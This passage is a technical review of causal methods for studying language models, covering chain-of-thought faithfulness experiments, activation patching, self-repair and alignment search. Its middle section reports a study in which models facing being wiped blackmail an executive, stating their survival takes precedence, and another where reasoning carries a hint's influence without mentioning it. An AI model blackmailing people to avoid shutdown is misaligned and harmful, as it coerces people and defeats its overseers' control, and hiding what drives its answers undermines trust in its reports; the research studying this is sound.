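Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested separately for an arrow from the reasoning to the answer and an arrow from the instruction to the answer. To test the first, they replaced a model's reasoning with correct steps or with steps containing random errors. To test the second, they kept the reasoning and either paraphrased the instruction or added a sentence suggesting a wrong answer. They drew an arrow if the change in accuracy was statistically significant at the 1% level. Some of the accuracies for GPT-3.5:

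| Condition | Addition | Multiplication | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning | 0.782 | 0.454 | 0.742 |
| Correct reasoning supplied | 0.768 | 0.638 | 1.000 |
| Corrupted reasoning supplied | 0.764 | 0.000 | 0.018 |
| Own reasoning, wrong answer suggested | 0.228 | 0.412 | 0.746 |

On GSM8K, the model's answer depended on the reasoning steps, and the suggestion had no effect. On addition problems, corrupting the steps barely changed accuracy, but a wrong suggestion sharply reduced it. Over 60% of the incorrect chains of thought for addition were followed by correct answers. Bao and colleagues describe this as explaining instead of reasoning.

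Across four models and six tasks, the tests detected a direct effect on the answer from the reasoning alone in only 4 of 24 cases, from the instruction alone in 5, from both in 10, and from neither in 5. These counts depend partly on sample size. A wrong suggestion lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.5 points on FOLIO, a logic task with 204 questions, and by 1.7 points on ProofWriter, which had 600. Only the ProofWriter drop was statistically significant, so FOLIO was counted as a case where the instruction has no direct effect.

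Bao and colleagues held each question fixed and changed only the instruction that introduced it. Even if the instruction has no direct effect on the answer, the numbers in the question might. Testing this requires changing the question while keeping the reasoning the same, as Paul and colleagues did. They found that the question had a direct effect of 1.0 for ChatGPT on GSM8K, which supports the simple chain from question to reasoning to answer, but the effect rose to 16.6 when GPT-4 supplied the reasoning.

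Prompting and training also changed how much the written reasoning affected the answers. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the reasoning's average effect on GPT-3.5's accuracy from 0.208 to 0.251. Across versions of Mistral-7B, the effect fell from 0.204 in the base model to 0.179 after training on instructions and 0.138 after further training on human preferences.

### Models trained to reason at length

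Newer models write a long draft, often with several attempts and corrections, and then a separate answer. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) therefore tests the steps within the draft separately from the step between the draft and the answer. The first test measures whether the draft's conclusion depends on its earlier steps, and counts a deliberate correction as a proper use of them. The second measures whether the final answer depends only on the draft, or whether the model does more reasoning while it writes the answer.

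Long drafts often repeat the same information, which makes the effect of a single edit harder to interpret. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) deleted single steps, replaced them with filler, paraphrased them or averaged out their content. The four interventions had highly correlated outcomes. The paper attributes this to redundancy, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps even when an important one was missing. Editing one step can therefore have no measurable effect even if the answer depends on a group of steps that includes it.

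Models can also repair a corrupted draft. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined cases where the thinking was wrong but the final answer was right. One explanation is that the model discards the draft and solves the problem again. To test this, the researchers removed the question, leaving only the corrupted draft. Models still gave some correct answers, especially the larger ones, so they must have extracted the problem from the faulty text. A score that treats every unchanged answer as evidence that the model ignored its reasoning would misclassify these cases.

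*RFEval* (2026) examines both the final answer and how the model responds to the inserted reasoning. It counts an open self-correction as faithful and a silent one as unfaithful, even though both can lead to the same answer.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, examined the effect of scoring only the questions a model first answered correctly, as Han and colleagues do. They used arithmetic tasks in which a program recalculates the right answer after each edit, so they could check whether the model's answer changed in the way it should. Let A be 1 for an appropriate change and C be 1 for an originally correct answer. The difference between the score on correct answers and the score on all answers is then

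gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

For example, suppose a model first solves 80 of 100 problems, and responds appropriately to the edit in 60 of those 80 and in 10 of the other 20. The selected score is 60/80 = 75%, and the full score is 70/100 = 70%. The covariance is 0.60 − 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.04, and dividing it by 0.80 gives the gap of 0.05 between the two scores.

GLM-5.3's gap over 1,000 problems was 7.4 percentage points, and all four models tested had a positive gap. Problems with more operations explained 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, and the rest is unexplained. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) calls the selection standard practice, and *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) used 600 problems that all nine of its models could solve.

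### Text the model would not have written

A model that has just read "What is 50 times 20?" would almost never write "30 times 2 is 60". The cross-world case forces the model to continue from such text, which may affect its answer differently than reasoning it wrote itself. Imai and colleagues pointed out this consistency problem for assigned mediators.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters whether the model could plausibly have produced the new text at the point of the edit. They call an edit on-policy if it could have, and off-policy otherwise. In their main scenario, a model in charge of a company's email learns that an executive who plans to wipe the model is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences into the reasoning that expressed doubt, ethical concern and the like. For off-policy edits,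 they wrote the sentences by hand or took them from other contexts. For on-policy edits, they had the model generate many continuations from the same point and picked those with the intended meaning.

The handwritten (off-policy) sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail, while some resampled ones eliminated it. Judging by the text right around the insertion, the model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the resampled ones. Earlier studies with handwritten edits may therefore have underestimated how much models depend on their reasoning, at least when making a decision.

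The handwritten and resampled sentences also differ in content, which weakens the comparison. One handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." A resampled one was "However, that's speculative", which responds to a specific plan in the sentence before. The resampled sentences may work better because they are more relevant rather than because the model wrote them. The pattern was partly reversed in mathematics, where the model carried on unaffected after 9.2% of handwritten sentences and 32.3% of resampled ones. This may be because a mathematical correction depends less on context.

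Text edits can also overstate how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compared them with changes to the network's internal values, using small Qwen3 models and simple lookup problems. About three quarters of the written steps affected the answer by the internal test, but text editing overstated the dependence in every condition, most of all on the easiest items. One possible reason is that the model can see the edited text and may simply copy it.

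A resampled sentence often repeats the original's idea because few other ideas fit the context. *Thought Anchors* (2025) therefore compares the original only with resampled sentences that differ in meaning. The removed idea can also return later in the reasoning, so Macar and colleagues keep resampling until it no longer reappears. Resampling can only measure the effects of text that the model is reasonably likely to write. No practical number of samples will produce the reasoning for 30 times 20 after a question about 50 times 20, so the method can't replace the full swap in the arithmetic example.

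Cutting the reasoning short is a compromise that takes less compute. *LIFT* (2025) removes a step and everything after it, then measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls. The model wrote all the remaining text, although the abrupt ending may also be unusual.

Some swaps use text that the model wrote itself and might have written anyway. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted growing portions of this reasoning after the same question without the hint and sampled 100 continuations from each portion. The hinted answer became more frequent as more of the text was included, usually gradually,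 without a jump at any one sentence. This is an indirect effect of the hint, measured in a cross-world case. Its size applies only to questions chosen because the hint worked, but the experiment shows that reasoning can transmit the influence of something it never mentions.

### Dependence on the text and reports of the computation

A model's answer can depend on written reasoning that misdescribes how the model found the answer. For example, a model might recall from its training that 50 times 20 is 1000, write out a long multiplication ending in 1000, and then copy the last number. Swapping the text would change the answer, so the indirect effect would be 1, even though the model never did the long multiplication. A model might also multiply internally, describe its method accurately, and take the answer from the internal result, in which case the written reasoning would be true but have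 no effect on the answer. Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning may be faithful in this sense. Like Paul and colleagues, they also acknowledge that their tests don't reveal the model's internal process.

Agreement between the reasoning and the answer is even weaker evidence that the answer depends on the reasoning. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) first checks whether a model's decision follows from its own intermediate result, then whether it still does after someone changes that result. A model can pass the first check without using the intermediate result, by reaching the same decision directly from the question, and only the second check detects this.

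In the blackmail scenario, some of the models' stated reasons seem to have had little influence on their decisions. The models sometimes wrote things like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When Macar and colleagues removed these sentences and resampled until the idea no longer appeared, the final decision hardly changed. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects. The researchers conclude, though not definitively, that the statements about survival probably rationalized the decision rather than drove it. Removing a sentence from the text doesn't remove a corresponding goal from the network, if it has one.

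## Experiments that change internal activations

Most of the computation between a question and an answer doesn't appear in any text. For every token, the network computes thousands of internal values, called activations, and a researcher who has the program can read or overwrite any of them during a run. The researcher can therefore treat a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer as the mediator and compute the direct and indirect effects exactly.

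McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe causal analysis of a neural network as almost the opposite of the usual situation in causal analysis. An epidemiologist knows what walking speed is, but not the equation that connects it to quality of life. Someone studying a network knows every equation and parameter and can intervene as often as they like, but the variables have no obvious meaning.

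### Patching one attention head

The models in these experiments are transformers, the standard design for language models. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it:

z_l = z_{l−1} + a_l + m_l

Here z_l is the stream after layer l. The term a_l comes from the attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and m_l comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the network rescales the stream and converts it into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Tokens with higher logits have higher probabilities. The only random step is sampling a token, so researchers who measure logits or probabilities don't have to reproduce any randomness.

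Activation patching means replacing an internal value during one run with its value from another run. Take "What is 50 times 20?" as the original question (A = 0) and "What is 30 times 20?" as the changed one (A = 1). The mediator M is the output of one attention head, and the outcome Y is the logit of "600" minus the logit of "1000". Four runs give every effect:

1. Run the original question and store the head's output, M(0). The outcome is Y(0, M(0)).
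2. Run the changed question and store M(1). The outcome is Y(1, M(1)).
3. Run the original question again, but overwrite the head's output with M(1) and let all later layers compute from there. The outcome is Y(0, M(1)).
4. Run the changed question again with M(0) in the head. The outcome is Y(1, M(0)).

The third run produces the cross-world counterfactual, in which one head has the output it would produce for the input with 30, while the rest of the network runs on the input with 50. Positivity isn't a problem, since the experimenter can set the head's output to any numbers.

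With invented outcomes, the four runs might give this:

| | Head's output from "50 times 20" | Head's output from "30 times 20" |
|---|---|---|
| Question: 50 times 20 | −4 | −1 |
| Question: 30 times 20 | 2 | 4 |

The total effect is 4 − (−4) = 8. Patching the head in the original question moves the outcome by 3 (the pure indirect effect), and restoring it in the changed question moves the outcome by 2 (the total indirect effect). Subtracting each indirect effect from the total gives the corresponding direct effects, 8 − 3 = 5 and 8 − 2 = 6.

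The direct effect here includes every path that bypasses this one head, including paths through the other heads and the MLPs. Choosing a different head as the mediator would change which effect is being measured. The two questions differ in a number and in the characters that express it, so these runs can't show whether the head carries meaning or wording.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) tested OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models on prompts such as "The nurse said that". They divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. For the nurse prompt, GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the new ratio divided by the old one, minus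 1, which is about 93 here. Across 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, the total effect averaged 112 for the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 for a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training.

The researchers tested neurons by overwriting their values at the position of the profession word. They tested attention heads with longer prompts, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". Changing "she" to "he" changes who the pronoun probably refers to. They then overwrote a head's attention weights, which determine how much the head draws on each earlier word.

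The effects were concentrated in a small share of the heads and neurons. In the small model, patching 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching every neuron.

The remaining heads and neurons may still affect the answer. Vig and colleagues found that many of them reduce the effect, and a small group can match the net effect while leaving out components whose effects cancel each other. For example, two components with effects of 6 and 4 match a total of 10 even if the network contains two more with effects of 3 and −3.

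Most of the selected neurons were in the first layer after the embeddings or in the embedding layer itself, which holds the values the network looks up for each word before it computes anything. Replacing all the embedding values of "nurse" with those of "man" would be the same as changing the word in the prompt, so a large effect there mainly confirms that the word matters, which was already clear from the total effect. The heads in the middle layers are more informative about how the network uses the word.

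Vig and colleagues also compared the effect of patching components jointly with the sum of their separate effects. For heads, the two differed by at most 11.3%. For the neurons of the small model, the separate effects added up to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. They conclude that neurons work synergistically. But part of the gap may come from measuring effects as changes in a ratio, because ratios multiply. If ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.6, each has an effect of 0.6 and the sum is 6. Together they multiply the ratio by 110, an effect of 109. On a logarithmic scale, these ten neurons would show no synergy.

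### One name for two indirect effects

Vig and colleagues report the pure indirect effect, while Ban and colleagues, who studied sentences like "Mia and Lin pushed a rock", report the total indirect effect. Both papers call what they report the natural indirect effect. For the invented head above, the pure indirect effect is 3 and the total indirect effect is 2. Adding the total indirect effect to the pure direct effect of 6 gives the total effect, 8, whereas adding the pure indirect effect gives 9.

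Vig and colleagues compared the effect of patching a head in GPT-2 before and after the prompt changed, and plotted one against the other for all heads and examples. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78. The interaction between patching and the prompt change was therefore small on average, although individual cases scattered around the line. This result may not hold for other models or other types of component.

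The experiment on sentence pairs also shows that the size of an effect depends on which outcome is measured. Nearly all of the six models that Ban and colleagues tested accepted the inference every time, both for "laughed", where it holds, and for "pushed a rock", where it needn't. A count of changed answers would therefore have shown almost no effect. But in five of the models, changing the verb phrase significantly raised the odds of rejecting the inference. In one of them, DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, the average log odds ratio was 0.856, meaning the odds were multiplied by about 2.4.

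In the four models where Ban and colleagues patched neurons, the effects were mostly in the middle layers. One exception was a neuron at the very start of DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, with an indirect effect of 0.67, or 79% of the total effect. The other neurons' shares can add up to more than the remaining 21%, because this neuron's influence passes through later neurons and is partly counted in their indirect effects too.

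### Arithmetic in GPT-J

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, searched models' internal activations for the calculation that Stolfo's earlier study of word problems had tested through inputs and outputs. Each prompt contained two solved examples and a question such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" They patched the output of one MLP or attention layer at one position at a time. Their main model was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

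Let r be the correct result of the question that supplied the activation, and r′ the result of the question that received it. P is the probability before patching and P* the probability after. The indirect effect is the average of two relative changes:

IE = ½ · {[P*(r) − P(r)] / P(r) + [P(r′) − P*(r′)] / P*(r′)}

The effect of patching is large if it makes the model favor the other question's result over its own. The effect stood out in the first MLP at the positions of the two numbers and, at the last position, in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. Plausibly, the early layers process the numbers, attention carries them to the end of the question, and the late MLPs produce the result.

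But those late MLPs might only have been passing on the numbers in the question. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues paired questions that have different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component between these questions should still have an effect if it carries the numbers, but not if it carries only the result. The MLPs in the later half of the network, at the last position, had accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLPs, on a logarithmic scale. With equal results, their share fell to 4.4%. It also fell in the three other models, including from 36.1% to 7.5% in LLaMA 7B. The attention layers kept roughly the same pattern, which is expected if they carry the numbers.

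The shares are better evidence here than the raw effects, because the formula behaves differently when the results are equal. If r = r′ and patching multiplies the probability of the result by q, then

IE = ½ · (q + 1/q) − 1

This measure is never negative, so increases and decreases in the probability both count as effects. It also gives small values for moderate changes: multiplying the probability by 1.5 gives an effect of only 0.08. Some of the drop in the raw effects would therefore occur for any component.

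Stolfo and colleagues also replaced digits with number words, which changes the surface structure of a question but not its deep structure. The late MLPs' share again fell when the results were equal, from 27.8% to 4.5%. In layer 19, half of the 400 neurons with the largest effects were the same for digits and words, compared with about 10% expected by chance. On a control task, where the model only had to find a number in the prompt, the overlap with arithmetic was 22% to 23%. So GPT-J seems to use some of the same components for arithmetic in both formats. However, the comparison considers only which neurons rank highest, not how large their effects are.

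### Stored and retrieved knowledge

Some systems search a collection of documents before they answer, so a fact in the answer can come from the retrieved text or from what the network learned in training. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, put these two sources into conflict in a system called ATLAS. When they asked for the capital of Sweden and supplied the sentence "In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Sweden", ATLAS answered "Milan". When the sentence was about the capital of Italy, it answered "Stockholm". But ATLAS also answered "Milan" when the sentence was about Milan becoming well known in Sweden, even though that doesn't answer the question.

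The main experiments used only questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without the text, so that it had the right answer available from training. The outcome was the logarithm of the ratio of the false answer's probability to the true answer's. In one experiment, the change from A = 0 to A = 1 replaced the true answer in the text with the false one. ATLAS mostly gave the answer in the text. Patching had the largest effects at the position of the replaced name, and MLPs in the middle layers transmitted more of the effect than attention did.

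In another experiment, the text always contained the false answer. Farahani and Johansson added random noise to the values representing the subject ("Sweden") or the relation ("is the capital of"), then restored the clean value of one component and measured how far the output moved back toward the false answer. Subject and relation mattered about equally for whether ATLAS copied from the text. The early layers responded mainly to these words and the later layers to the name to be copied, so ATLAS may first assess whether the text is relevant and then extract the answer.

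Restoring a component in a damaged run tests whether it is sufficient to bring back the answer, while damaging it in a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ greatly. Suppose two heads both carry the subject, either is enough for the answer, and noise in the text disables both. Restoring one head brings the answer back, so by that test each head has the full effect. Damaging one head in the clean run changes nothing, so by that test each has no effect. If the network needs both heads, the results are reversed. In the notation used above, one experiment measures the pure indirect effect of the noise and the other measures the total indirect effect.

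### Following one path

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it, so it doesn't show which later components carry the head's effect. To find out, Farahani and Johansson restored a value while holding all MLPs, or all attention layers, at their values from the damaged run. The part of the effect that disappears must have passed through the layers they held fixed.

Path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in 2023, does this for individual connections. To measure how much a head in layer 5 affects the answer through a head in layer 9, a researcher can proceed as follows:

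1. Run the original and the changed question and store all activations.
2. Run the original question with the layer 5 head's output from the changed question. Hold all other heads and MLPs between the two heads at their original values, and record what the layer 9 head now computes.
3. Run the original question once more with only the layer 9 head set to this recorded output, and let the later layers respond.

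The amount the answer changes in the last run is the effect along the chosen path, which goes from the layer 5 head directly to the layer 9 head and then to the output. This is a path-specific effect in Pearl's sense. A transformer has an enormous number of such paths, so researchers must choose which to test.

The shortest path runs from a component straight to the output scores. Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, and the logits depend linearly on the stream once its rescaling is fixed, the logit of a token is a sum:

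logit = w · C_1 + w · C_2 + ... + constant

Component i contributes w · C_i to a token's logit, where C_i is the component's output at the last position and w is a vector specific to that token. Replacing C_i with another value C_i′ while holding all later layers fixed changes the logit by w · (C_i′ − C_i), which McGrath and colleagues call the component's direct effect. Only components at the last position have a direct effect; those at earlier positions can affect the answer only through attention.

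Vig and colleagues use "direct effect" for the part of the prompt's effect that bypasses the head, whereas McGrath and colleagues use it for the part of the head's own effect that bypasses the later layers. When both are measured on the same scale, the prompt's pure indirect effect through a head equals the head's total effect, which consists of the head's direct effect and the later layers' response.

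### When later layers compensate

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, removing a layer's output did less damage than its direct effect suggested. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport played by Honus Wagner (baseball), and removed one layer's output at a time by replacing it with that layer's output from other prompts. One would expect the damage to be at least as large as the direct effect, and probably larger, because later layers also lose an input.

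This happened because later layers changed their output. For example, when the researchers removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the correct answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the loss. The model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy.

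*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) looks for the same behavior in single attention heads, using ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to that logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

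In a slightly larger invented case, several parts of the network respond:

| Contribution to the correct token's logit | Intact network | Head removed |
|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| A later attention head | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| A later MLP | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Sum | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Logit after the change in rescaling | 4.7 | 4.2 |

The head's direct effect falls by 2.0, but the logit falls by only 0.5. The self-repair is 1.5, of which 0.8 comes from the later head, 0.5 from the MLP and 0.2 from the rescaling.

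The MLP had been cancelling part of what the first head wrote, so the head's net contribution in the intact network was closer to 1.5 than to 2.0, and the direct effect overstates its role. The later head, by contrast, did little until the first head was removed. Because of its response, the damage from the removal understates what the first head normally does. Holding the later head at 0.5 would prevent this response, but the experiment would then no longer show what the whole network does without the first head.

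The rescaling is simple arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the size of the stream. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number S′, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer with no other components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

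Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.3, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head's contribution leaves 14.7, and rescaling by 1.02 raises this to 14.994. The logit therefore falls by only 0.006, because the 2% change in scale offsets almost all of the head's direct effect. Across many layers, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they describe this as a rough indication.

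Self-repair also varied by token, even for the same head. Later layers might compensate for almost none of the damage on one token and overcompensate on another, so no fixed correction factor can convert the damage into the direct effect. Within the MLPs, a few neurons often did much of the repair, but which neurons did so varied by prompt.

It is uncertain why networks compensate for broken components. Rushing and Nanda discuss the possibility that each layer reduces the error left in the residual stream's current estimate of the answer. On this account, if an early head doesn't make its usual correction, the error remains in the stream and a later head can correct it. In support of this, some "backup" heads that seem idle in one task do the same job as the main heads in other text, even in an intact network. As evidence against it, they mention that some basic kinds of heads don't seem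 to be repaired at all. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break components and so favor networks that can work without them.

Self-repair interferes less with identifying the components of a mechanism than with measuring how much each contributes. Repair is usually incomplete, so removing an important component normally still has some visible effect. However, Rushing and Nanda warn that researchers may wrongly include or exclude borderline components if the amount of repair varies between components. Removing several components together can expose a backup that single removals miss, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

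### Choices that the equations don't settle

A network's equations determine the result of a patch once a researcher has specified it. They don't determine which patch to make.

The influence that the experiment measures depends on the comparison question. If the original question is "What is 50 times 20?", patching from "What is 30 times 20?" finds components that respond to the number, patching from "What is fifty times 20?" finds those that respond to its format, and patching from "What is 50 plus 20?" finds those that respond to the operation. In the arithmetic experiments, the late MLPs of GPT-J looked central or nearly irrelevant depending on whether the two questions had the same result.

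The replacement value also matters. Researchers can set a head's output to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on another text. Using the value from a closely matched question removes only the information that differs between the two questions, while zero also removes what they share, such as the fact that the answer should be a number. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M, a small model, contributed most. Setting the head's output to zero shrank the residual stream on all of these tokens, while using the average shrank it on 98.75% of them and using values from other texts shrank it on 90.66%. For another head of that model, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it. Values from other texts avoid some of this distortion but vary a lot, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative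 prompts.

The choice of mediator can make a result trivial. Vig and colleagues note that patching all neurons at once gives the total effect by definition, because the input can affect the answer only through those neurons. Patching a single neuron may have a tiny effect because the network spreads information over many neurons. Farahani and Johansson restored MLPs and attention in blocks of six consecutive layers, whereas Stolfo and colleagues patched one layer at a time, so the sizes of their effects aren't comparable.

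None of these mediators is the deep or surface structure of the question, so patching them doesn't supply the missing outcome for masked questions. To get that outcome, a researcher would have to know which activations represent the question's wording and which represent its meaning, and the network may not separate the two. Some researchers therefore patch learned directions, which are combinations of many neurons meant to represent one abstract variable.

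Patched runs also put the network into states that may not arise from any input. In the multiplication example, one head behaves as if the question contained 30 while the others have processed 50. The network wasn't trained on such mixtures, just as a model isn't trained to continue from reasoning about a different question. The computed effect is exact for this artificial state, but the same component may work differently in normal use. Rushing and Nanda recommend staying closer to normal activations by not setting activations to zero, holding the rescaling fixed, or patching single paths instead of whole components. They first assumed that the repair was purposeful, then found that part of it was a side effect of how their interventions changed the size of the residual stream.

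## Testing whether abstract structure is represented inside the model

Editing a question can show that its meaning affects the answer, and patching can show which components carry an effect, but neither shows that a component represents the meaning. To connect these results, a researcher would have to find an internal variable that keeps its value when only the wording changes, and show that changing this value changes the answer correctly. For example, the variable should have the same value for "What is 50 times 20?" and "How much is 20 multiplied by 50?", and replacing that value with the one from "What is 30 times 20?" should change the answer from 1,000 to 600.

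As a shortcut, researchers often train a probe, a small model that predicts a property of the text from the network's activations. But a probe can detect information that the network never uses, so researchers also need an intervention.

### Swapping one step of a calculation

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a test based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. The researcher first writes down a high-level causal model, which is a hypothesis about the steps of the computation. For the question "What is 3 plus 4 plus 5?", it could be

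V = a + b
Y = V + c

where V is the intermediate sum. The researcher then picks a second question, such as "What is 6 plus 2 plus 1?". The question that receives a value is the base, and the one that supplies it is the source. In the base, V is 7 and the answer is 12. In the source, V is 8 and the answer is 9. Putting the source's V into the base gives 8 + 5 = 13.

An interchange intervention makes the same swap in the network. The researcher copies the internal state that supposedly holds V from the source run into the base run, then checks whether the network answers 13. Other hypotheses predict other answers:

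| What the copied state holds | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 13 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 6 |
| The final answer | 9 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 12 |

This is activation patching with a stricter standard, because the answer has to change to a particular number. The test can also vary the wording. Patching from "Add six and two, then add one" should also give 13, and patching from "What is 5 plus 2 plus 1?" should leave the answer at 12, because its V is also 7.

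Testing the hypothesis requires an alignment between the algorithm and the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) formally defines this alignment. Each high-level variable gets its own group of low-level variables and a rule that translates the group's values into values of the high-level variable, and some low-level variables may belong to no group. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the two have matching effects. In practice, researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

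### Learning where the variable is

A variable needn't occupy neurons of its own. Suppose a toy network stores the intermediate sum V and the last number c in two neurons,

h1 = V + c
h2 = V − c

and answers with the value of h1. The base state is (12, 2) and the source state is (9, 7). Copying the first neuron gives the answer 9, and copying the second leaves it at 12. Neither gives 13, although the network does contain V, spread across both neurons.

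The remedy is to swap a direction instead of a neuron. If b is the base state, s the source state and **a** a direction of length 1, the new state is

b + (s·a − b·a)a

where the dot multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. For the direction (1, 1)/√2, the formula adds (1, 1) to the base state. The result is (13, 3), so the network answers 13.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns the direction. It performs many swaps and gradually adjusts the direction to make the algorithm's answers more probable, while keeping the network's parameters fixed. The general version learns a rotation of the whole internal state and assigns several of the new coordinates to each variable. *Addressing divergent representations from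 causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also includes a set of coordinates for activity that doesn't affect the behavior under study. Researchers originally had to search by hand for the number of coordinates a variable needs, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn this number too.

Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments for two relations, equality and lexical entailment (whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal"). They then found that the entailment representation consisted of representations of the individual words, while the equality representation didn't break down in this way. The sum is ambiguous in the same way, because copying the 6 and the 2 separately would give 13, just as copying their total would. A successful swap of V therefore doesn't show that the network has already added the numbers, so a researcher also has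 to check whether the state differs between 6 + 2 and 5 + 3.

### One intervention for several sentence types

In "I know who the man liked", the verb has no object after it because "who" already fills that role. Linguists call this a filler-gap dependency. It also occurs in sentences that look quite different, such as "It was the boy that the man liked" and "Actually, the boy the man liked". *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether an intervention learned on some of these constructions works on others.

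They used seven constructions and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each sentence with a filler had a partner without one. "I know who the man liked" can end there, but "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". They used distributed alignment search to learn a single direction at each word position and layer. Copying the model's activation along that direction from a sentence with a filler into its partner should make the partner more likely to end without an object. They also learned directions with one construction left out, then applied them to that construction.

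In sentences with one clause, the effect on the new construction was significantly stronger than on two control tasks at every word position. One control was agreement between subject and verb. The other had the same possible endings, but the choice between them depended on the verb instead of a filler. The coefficients of their regression for the smallest model imply the following average scores, where a higher score means that the intervention favored the expected ending more strongly:

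| | At the filler | At the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Training construction, same animacy | 4.04 | 11.55 |
| New construction, same animacy | 1.98 | 10.83 |
| Training construction, different animacy | 1.16 | 7.09 |
| New construction, different animacy | 0.54 | 6.77 |

At the verb, a direction learned on other constructions works almost as well as one trained on the same construction, which is good evidence for a shared representation. But the effect weakens considerably when the filler switches between a person ("who") and a thing ("what"). The usual linguistic account of filler-gap dependencies gives this distinction, called animacy, no such role, so the learned direction isn't purely a marker of grammatical structure.

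Embedded questions and relative clauses benefited less from directions learned on other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models develop separate mechanisms for frequent constructions and reuse them for rare ones. In a collection of 16,622 sentences, they counted 504 relative clauses and 308 embedded questions, but only 6 examples each of topicalization ("Actually, the boy the man liked") and pseudo-clefts. Topicalization and relative clauses don't fully fit this pattern. Topicalization is rare but gained little from the other constructions, and directions learned on relative clauses, the most frequent construction, transferred poorly. They point out that both differ grammatically from most of the other constructions. This may explain the exceptions, but with so few constructions, the effects of frequency and grammatical similarity are hard to separate.

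Directions learned on short sentences also transferred unevenly to longer ones, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The effect weakened at "said" but had recovered by "liked".

These results show that sentences with different surface structures can share an internal direction that affects what the model predicts next. They don't locate deep structure in the sense of core meaning, because a filler-gap dependency is part of a sentence's grammar and doesn't determine the correct answer to a question.

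### Syntactic phases in thirteen models

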